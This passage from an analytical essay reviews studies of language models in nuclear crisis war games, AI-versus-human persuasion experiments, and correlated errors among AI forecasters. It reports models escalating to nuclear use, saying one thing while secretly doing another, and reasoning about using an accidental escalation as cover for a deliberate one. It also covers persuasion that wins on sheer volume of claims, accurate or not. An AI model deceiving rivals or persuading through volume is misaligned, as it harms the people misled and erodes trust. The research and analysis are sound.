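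Finally, a strategist can revise a plan as events unfold. Barak and Edelman mainly criticize plans that depend on long chains of moves and countermoves, but long-term goals don't always need such plans. A company that wants to dominate its industry in ten years can build up cash, customers and allies, which would be useful in most futures, and decide its next step when it learns more. This approach depends on noticing changes quickly and responding well, especially when an opponent is adapting too. The contest didn't test forecasters against an adapting opponent, because none of the 30 ventures was trying to defeat them.

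## Crisis war games: strategy learned from books

In a crisis war game, players take charge of a country during a confrontation that could turn into a war. The organizers describe the situation, the players choose a response, and the organizers work out what happens next. Armed forces use these games to train officers and to study questions they can't answer from history. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) explains that games are one of the few ways to study how leaders might behave in a nuclear war between two states, because there has never been one.

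A language model playing a head of government in a nuclear crisis has little to draw on except a few close calls and a large body of theory, memoirs and novels. This makes war games a demanding test of judgment learned from text.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

An early comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), gave the same war game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the game, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the US president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. They first recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes casualties among the Chinese militia, and the players recommend what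 to do next.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and later to increase defense production. Among expert teams that began with de-escalatory moves, 65 percent turned aggressive after the misfire, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and about 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

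The models could also react strangely to instructions. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

The researchers designed the game to have no best response. The results therefore show how closely the models resembled the experts, but not which group had better judgment.

In each simulated game, one model wrote the whole discussion among six team members before choosing the team's actions. The members made short statements, rarely disagreed and mostly ignored one another's arguments, a pattern the researchers called "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion did not help. Describing all the members as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the team's choices.

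A real council is useful because its members raise different objections, and one model writing all the parts did not reproduce this. Six separate copies with different instructions might argue better, but they could still make the same errors. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, and Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to improve further.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

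In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and secretly chose its real one, which could differ. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved simultaneously.

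By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes mainly on military targets, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, the kind that destroys cities. Three games ended in strategic nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The threats seldom worked, since the rival de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

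Payne sees signs of deception in the gap between what the models announced and what they did. Claude did what it had announced in 84 percent of its low-level actions, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions went further than announced. He interprets this as building trust and then exploiting it. Part of the pattern may come from sorting the actions by level, because a player's more extreme moves are more likely to exceed its announcements whatever its motives.

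The models' written reasoning is better evidence. In one game, Claude noted that its rival did not know a recent escalation had been an accident, and that this could provide cover for a deliberate one. That reasoning requires keeping track of what an opponent believes and seeing how to exploit it. The models reasoned this way without being told to deceive, although assessing how their rivals thought was part of the game.

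Their forecasts are harder to judge. Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on a scale where all-out nuclear war scores 1,000. Every conventional option, from a diplomatic protest to full mobilization, falls within the first 100 points, so a miss of that size could be trivial or enormous.

Deadlines changed the results dramatically. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

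| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint while its rivals took territory, but when there was a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game. In one 12-turn game against GPT-5.2, Claude was far ahead on turn 11. Claude noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but still predicted that it would only demonstrate them. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities and won the game.

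The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some involving a threat to the nation's survival, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, a model that seems cautious in one test may behave very differently in another, which would make its judgment hard to certify in advance.

### How much the rules explain

The scoring rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. The models did not have access to the numbers, but their briefings also encouraged escalation. According to one, the country would lose its allies if it backed down, and according to another, it faced certain destruction if it failed to strike first. Refusing to concede may have been a sensible way to play this game, so it is weak evidence of how the models would behave in a real crisis.

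The figure for nuclear use may also be too high, because it seems to count every action from a tactical strike upward, including two higher options that are only threats.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, criticizes the random accidents that Payne added to represent the confusion of war. The accidents could only make an action more extreme. They happened 46 times and caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. In one of those wars, Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, but an accident turned the warning into an attack on cities. Gemini's large forecasting error was therefore partly due to bad luck.

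Later work found much less nuclear use. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe games at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which AI players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. Players used nuclear weapons only when the organizers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times, and League and Dawson cannot say whether the stated goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

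*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. On questions about a crisis or conflict, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Both this study and Payne's included GPT-5.2.

Some of the gap comes from counting answers in one study and whole games in the other. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

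1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent

That is about half of Payne's figure. The rest could come from the scoring, the briefings or two rivals provoking each other over many turns, which can't happen in a single question. Alarming wording alone probably explains little, because when Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike, the share of nuclear threats and strikes rose by at most 8 percentage points.

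The answers were also unstable. The researchers asked each crisis question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Someone could ask many copies and take the most common answer, but League and Dawson point out that repetition doesn't remove a bias built into the model.

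These studies show that models can talk and plan like strategists, and that small changes to a game can greatly alter what they do. They don't show whether models have the judgment of a competent strategist, which premise 1 requires, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and Payne's models played only other models.

### What strategic writing leaves out

Panda and Reddie think we should expect the escalation, given the texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. There is much less writing on how to end a limited nuclear war, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. The war-gaming researcher Jacquelyn Schneider has noticed the same tendency. According to VICE's *Could AI Trigger a Nuclear War?*, she compares the models to Curtis LeMay, an American general known for his enthusiasm for nuclear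 weapons. One possible reason is that military literature has more about conflicts that escalated than about those that people avoided.

Memoirs and histories are also distorted because survivors write them afterward, knowing how events turned out. Payne applies this to the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons. It has held since 1945, but every crisis between nuclear powers that anyone has written about ended without nuclear use, so the norm may be weaker than it looks. People also seldom write books about ordinary failures, such as a bluff that nobody noticed or a negotiation that slowly came to nothing.

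Historians can also pick out the warning signs that mattered because they know a war followed. A model that learns from their accounts may become good at listing warning signs without learning how much weight to give each one. On turn 11, Claude named the danger but mistakenly forecast something milder, which fits this explanation. People make the same mistake, so this one example is weak evidence.

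Some strategic writing is meant to mislead. Governments tend to overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on others believing them, while officials discuss their doubts in private. For example, President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, and his advisers hid the promise for years. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, later admitted removing the explicit deal from it. Readers of the early accounts learned that firmness had worked, but not that a concession had also played a part.

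But the truth did come out, and models can also learn from the later histories. Recordings of Kennedy's advisers preserve about 260,000 words of their private discussions. So the written record as a whole is more accurate than its worst books, although corrections can take decades and may never come for less famous events.

Experienced people never write down much of what they know. Panda and Reddie note that war game players bring professional beliefs and habits of interpretation that may not come up even in an interview. An officer may know which reports to distrust, or how long an order really takes to carry out. War games bring out some of this knowledge because players have to act on it and then explain themselves.

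For events that have never happened, a model can learn only from theory and fiction, so it may fall back on the nearest familiar story. In Napoleonic games run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation in the game. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists a failure of strategic imagination among the dangers of war games run with language models, and argues that such games should not inform real planning without an auditable safety case.

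If the texts a model learns from shape its judgment, the language it reasons in might matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether cultural associations in a language could strengthen restraint. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. This is consistent with models learning attitudes from their training texts, but it doesn't show that writing about strategy in particular causes escalation.

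### How a model might make up for the gaps

People also learn strategy from books. Staff colleges, which prepare officers for senior posts, assign many authors whose work models were trained on. But their students arrive with years of service, and they practice in exercises where instructors can correct them. This reply is therefore weak for ordinary military planning. It is stronger for nuclear war, because no living officer has fought one, so human experts also depend on theory. None of these war games compared people who had only read about strategy with people who had practiced it, so they provide no direct evidence for the reply.

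A model might also infer causes that no author stated. By comparing thousands of accounts, it could find that leaders who describe themselves as decisive tend to leave out the same kinds of luck. The evidence that models can make such inferences is mixed. Payne's models worked out their rivals' habits during a game and used them to plan, which goes beyond repeating a text. However, those rivals were also language models, and a model trained on similar material could probably predict them more easily. The repeated invasion of Russia is evidence against such inference, because a model that understood why Napoleon invaded should have recognized when those reasons no longer applied.

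The best-supported reply is that training on outcomes can correct what imitation misses. But the evidence comes from board games such as Diplomacy, where AI systems trained on both human records and practice games played much better than systems trained only to imitate humans.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned its restraint from training that rewarded answers people rated highly, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the training taught the model to sound and act responsibly until a deadline made restraint a disadvantage. The raters didn't know which choices turn out well in a crisis, so their ratings couldn't teach the model that.

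Developers could instead reward a model for winning simulated crises, which are easy to run in large numbers. The model would learn whatever the simulation rewards, so under Payne's scoring it would probably learn to escalate sooner, and nobody could check that lesson against a real nuclear war. Training on outcomes is more promising for parts of strategy that people repeat often and can judge quickly, such as bargaining over a price or changing someone's mind in a conversation.

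## A persuasion contest that speed decided

Researchers can measure persuasion within minutes by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; also titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) used this method to compare AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick the most favorable analysis afterward.

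One of the experiments slowed the AI to human speed. This is an unusually direct test of premise 2, the claim that running faster gives an advantage in a contest.

### How the contest worked

In the first three experiments, participants answered three questions about a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average of their answers measured how much they agreed with it. A website then paired them at random with an AI model or a human persuader for a text chat, without telling them which. The two sides took turns, and a typical chat lasted 14 minutes. Afterward, participants answered the same questions again.

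A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how much more people agreed after talking to the persuader than the control group did. If agreement averages 50 after a control chat and 58 after a chat with a debater, the debater's effect is 8 percentage points.

The AI side consisted of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told them to rely on information, which earlier work had found to be the most effective approach, so the models did not have to work out a general strategy themselves.

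They faced four groups of people:

- Random laypeople were ordinary online survey workers.
- Selected laypeople were the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

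The debaters also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, and picked the ones they expected to argue best.

| Opponents | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
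| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The four best persuaders in each group except the random laypeople won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus of about £8 per conversation, depending on how well they did relative to the AI.

No individual clearly beat the AI either. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. The estimation method pulls each person's score toward the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 scores were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

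### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by improving the people and handicapping the AI.

First, they coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in it. Afterward they wrote messages that were 19 percent longer, with more facts in them. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be luck. The AI still led them by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 in the first experiment. (The lead of 4.6 in the table is smaller because it compares the debaters with the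 AI's average across three experiments.)

Then the researchers throttled the AI. They delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models follow word limits loosely, so every day the researchers set a new limit to correct for earlier overshooting or undershooting. If E is the intended average, M the average so far and p the share of the conversations already collected, the new limit is

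limit = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

For example, if the first 40 percent of conversations averaged 60 words a message, the limit for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words. The final average was 55.

At this length and pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The AI at full speed beat the throttled AI by 4.2 points.

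This is direct evidence that throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time, can substitute for better rhetoric. The throttled and unthrottled versions of the AI had the same weights, argued for the same positions and were assigned people at random. Any skill at choosing arguments was therefore the same in both versions, except where short messages prevented the AI from using it. The AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion when slowed to human pace, and more persuasive than every group of people in the study at full pace. The interval is consistent with a small difference in skill between the AI and the debaters, but not with one large enough to explain most of the original lead.

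The AI wrote about 500 times as many words per second as the debaters, but its conversations changed people's minds only about 1.4 times as much. One reason is that the listener still reads at human speed. At 240 words a minute, a typical pace for an adult, a 294-word message takes over a minute to read, and the listener then has to write a reply. This reading and writing time is the serial fraction in the speedup formula.

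### Speed, length or seeming human

The throttled AI was slower and wrote shorter messages, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of speed and message length. Separating them would take two more versions of the AI, one that sends long messages slowly and one that sends short messages immediately.

In practice, speed makes long messages possible. At the debaters' pace of 34 words a minute, a 294-word message would take almost nine minutes to write, more than half of a typical conversation. But people can also send long messages by pasting in text they wrote earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. If length is what matters, a campaign with a good library of prepared answers could close much of the gap with the AI.

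There is some evidence that a written message can produce much of the persuasive effect without a conversation. In an earlier study by the same group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a single 200-word message. The difference was 2.9 points, so the message alone must have moved readers by about 7 points. The selected laypeople and the canvassers achieved roughly the same in a whole conversation, although the issues and participants were different. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between single messages and conversations, but it included only four conversational comparisons.

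Studies of length alone have had mixed results. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that longer messages were generally more persuasive, but the listeners were other AI models. With human users, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much it persuaded them. If longer messages do persuade people more, it is probably because of what the extra words contain.

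There is less research on speed alone. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), users rated an AI character as less competent and less engaging when it took 6.5 seconds to answer instead of 1.5. The researchers did not measure persuasion, but a 92-second wait might well hurt more.

Throttling also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, and that may have made it less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, though a language model wrote every reply. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less, apparently because they saw no point trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.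 A 294-word reply that appears instantly strongly suggests that a machine wrote it. So part of the advantage that seems to come from throughput may come from people arguing back less when they think they are talking to a machine.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by delivering more information. An automated system picked out every checkable claim in the conversations and looked it up on the web. The unthrottled AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the throttled AI about 12. The researchers compared 13 groups of conversations, each from one kind of persuader or one AI model. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

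On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount. The increase from 12 claims to 37, which is 1.6 doublings, came with 4.2 extra points, or about 2.6 per doubling. The next 2.6 points would take 74 claims, or one every 11 seconds for 14 minutes. Few people could follow that, so the AI may already have been close to the most a listener can take in.

The participants' ratings also support this explanation. Throttling lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how enjoyable they found the conversation and how well their partner had understood them fell only about half as much.

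Still, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54 percent, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they made only between four and five afterward. The throttled AI made more than twice as many in messages of about the same length, but only tied with them. Either the debaters chose their facts better, or they persuaded people in ways that a count of facts doesn't measure. This fits the substitution argument, because it suggests that the AI got less out of each claim and won by making far more of them.

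It is unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. This last possibility is worrying because the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false.

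### Pennies for charity

In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to donate real money to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so they knew the cause well. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

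Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser, a difference of 14.7 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who did gave larger amounts.

The researchers did not repeat this experiment with an AI whose output was throttled, so it does not show that throughput was responsible for the result. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on every method of persuasion they were asked about, and the biggest difference was in how much it had helped them make a concrete plan to give. The AI may simply have been the better fundraiser in this format.

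Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reasonably objects that the donations were fractions of a pound, so we might learn little from them about real giving. Someone who gives away 50 pence of an unexpected bonus has not necessarily become a donor, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect when they offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later.

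### Listeners who are free to leave

The effect on opinions also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments answered the policy questions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the AI ahead by only 1.5 points. Persuaders who want a lasting change would probably have to talk to people repeatedly.

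The contest took place entirely in writing, which matters a lot if throughput explains the result. People speak at about 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters typed. An AI on the telephone can't talk much faster than that and still be understood, so it would lose most of its advantage in pace. It could still recall facts faster than a person, and might fit more of them into the same number of words.

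The participants were also paid to listen, and no rival replied to the AI, as one would in a real campaign. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that language models arguing for conspiracy theories raised people's belief in them, but that a later correction reversed the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested when people were shown its instructions before the conversation and told that it was trying to persuade them. A label saying only that it was an AI made little difference.

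The biggest obstacle to AI persuasion may be getting people to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the US midterm elections and found almost none. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 percent replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters texted would stay engaged that long. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and still did worse than the polls had predicted. That is weaker evidence, because an advertisement is not a conversation and many other things affect an election.

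The cost estimates support the same conclusion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The conversation itself has become almost free, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half because the campaign still has to find people who will talk. Linch, who gives more weight to real-world effects than to experiments, estimates with moderate uncertainty that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of an average person and that of an average professional.

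### From one listener to an institution

Persuading individuals is only part of a strategy against an institution. A strategist trying to change a company's policy also has to work out which people really decide, what each of them wants and whom to approach first. The study didn't test whether an AI could do this, because the researchers decided whom the AI would talk to, what it would argue for and when.

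The people who run institutions are also harder to persuade than survey participants. They usually know the subject, and the AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). They hear from rival advocates and often take months to decide, by which time most of the effect measured here would have faded. They also talk to one another, so if a false claim convinces one board member, the others may still reject it.

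Copies could make up for some of this. In the experiments, people assigned to a human persuader sometimes had to wait for one to be free, while the AI could always take another conversation. A strategist with many copies could talk to every board member, their advisers and their constituents in the same week, and do it again the next month. But nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, and a board that noticed the campaign might turn against it.

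Institutions can also be vulnerable to large numbers of comments, even if no one is persuaded in conversation. In June 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. According to GovTech, more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Canary Media reports that the board rejected the plan 7 to 5, and that environmental groups have asked officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake.

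With a margin that small, the comments might have decided the vote, but nobody has established that they did. If they did, it was probably because there were 20,000 of them, not because they made better arguments than 200 would have. Regulators count comments because a large number was a fair sign of public feeling when each one took a person some effort to write. A board that checked who had sent the comments would be much harder to influence this way, however quickly a machine could write them.

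## Forecasting errors that models share

Twenty thousand comments might sway a regulator even if they all make the same argument. But when many copies of an AI pool their judgment to decide what to do, having more copies helps only if they make different mistakes. Premise 3, that running many copies gives a further advantage, therefore depends partly on how often AI models make the same mistakes.

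### Why independent judges help

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority vote is more reliable than any single voter if the voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 3 voters is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 percent, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is less reliable than a single voter. With voters who are right 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

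Independence is essential. If 100 of the voters repeat what the other one thinks, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, and adding more voters who do the same doesn't change that. Most real groups fall between full independence and full repetition. The effective number measures where a group falls by giving the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the group's.

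Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and don't lean in either direction, and each one's error has variance v. Let r be the average correlation between two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of the n forecasts then has an error with variance

(n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v) / n² = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent forecasters has an error with variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

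effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r and never passes it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling for panels of AI judges.

| Forecasters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

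The typical error shrinks with the square root of the effective number of independent forecasts. A very large group can cut it by about 55 percent when the correlation between errors is 0.2, but by at most 12 percent when the correlation is 0.77.

### How closely models' errors match

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each model's probability and correlated the errors between models. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for the other two pairs. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

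If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.77, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 1.3 independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, a large crowd is equivalent to about five. Spiro gives 1.3 as the figure for the three models, but the formula above gives 1.2.

The contrast with people is probably overstated, because Spiro took the human range from earlier research on other questions, and surprising outcomes raise the correlation for any forecasters. If two people independently give an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, both miss by 0.9. But surprises can't explain all of the models' error. The human crowd on Metaculus had an average squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, about half that of the models, so at least half of the models' error was probably avoidable. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes of older questions, but leaving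 out the questions most likely to be affected raised the correlation slightly, to 0.78.

The correlation understates the problem in another respect, because it doesn't measure constant bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove that bias.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 people had given. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, no better than the best single model. Kohli calculated that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent.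 When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on items like these, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison with models favors people because human opinion defined the right answers. Kohli also drew the ten answers from a pool, so the estimate cannot show any habits that individuals carry from one item to the next. Still, Kohli's comparison agrees with Spiro's that people's errors overlap less than models' errors do.

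### What predicts shared failure

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In the other, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often.

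More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This counts against premise 3, because the models with good enough judgment to plan strategy may also have the most overlapping mistakes. Part of the pattern may be harmless, though, because accurate models get only the hardest questions wrong, and those may contain one especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

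Multiple-choice tests can also make models' errors overlap for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same questions with the options in different orders. Apart from overall skill, preferences for certain answer letters produced the largest pattern in which questions the models got right together. One small model answered "A" 81 percent of the time and accounted for much of the effect. Such a habit would not matter to a strategist writing a plan, but the errors in Spiro's forecasts matched closely even without answer letters.

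Choosing models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, at 0.60. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models respond to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how many patterns each pair's texts had in common. Pairs with fewer common patterns also shared fewer failures on ten separate tests. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was about half as high in the least similar pairs as in the most similar. Differences in the texts' meaning did not help identify pairs with fewer shared failures. The compression measure is only a rough guide, since difference on this measure had a correlation of −0.22 with shared failure after controlling for accuracy and meaning, and even the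 least similar pairs failed together more often than chance.

A model with unusual errors can improve a group's forecasts more than a more accurate model would. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team included Grok 4, which ranked third on its own. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because those two made similar forecasts. With so few questions, the exact figures are uncertain. In the Kickstarter contest, pooling forecasts rarely beat the best model, partly because the other forecasters were much weaker.

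### Copies of one model

These studies mostly compare different models, but the substitution argument is about copies of one. Two copies can still give different answers to the same question because a model chooses its words partly at random. Each copy's error therefore has two parts:

error = bias of the model on this question + random variation of this copy

Averaging forecasts from many copies of a model reduces random variation but not the bias the copies share. Suppose the right forecast is 30 percent, and a model's answers average 45 percent with a typical spread of 10 points. A single copy typically misses by about 18 points (the square root of 15² + 10²). Averaging a hundred copies reduces the error to about 15 points, and averaging a million would not noticeably reduce it further.

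Condorcet's theorem can mislead here because it assumes that voters err independently, and copies of a model may share errors. If each copy independently has a 60 percent chance of getting every question right, the majority of 101 copies is right about 98 percent of the time. But if every copy gets the same 60 percent of questions right and always fails on the rest, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, even though the model's average accuracy is the same. Most models are probably somewhere in between, so a vote among copies, like a low temperature in the chess experiments, removes occasional slips but makes the model's usual mistakes almost certain.

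Ali's experiments support the view that the random part of a model's error can be averaged away. In twelve sets of repeated answers from single models, Ali found no sign that random errors on one question were correlated with random errors on another. They were correlated when all the answers in a run used the same random seed (the number that starts the random choices) or the same example questions. An operator who gives every copy identical instructions might therefore make even their random errors overlap.

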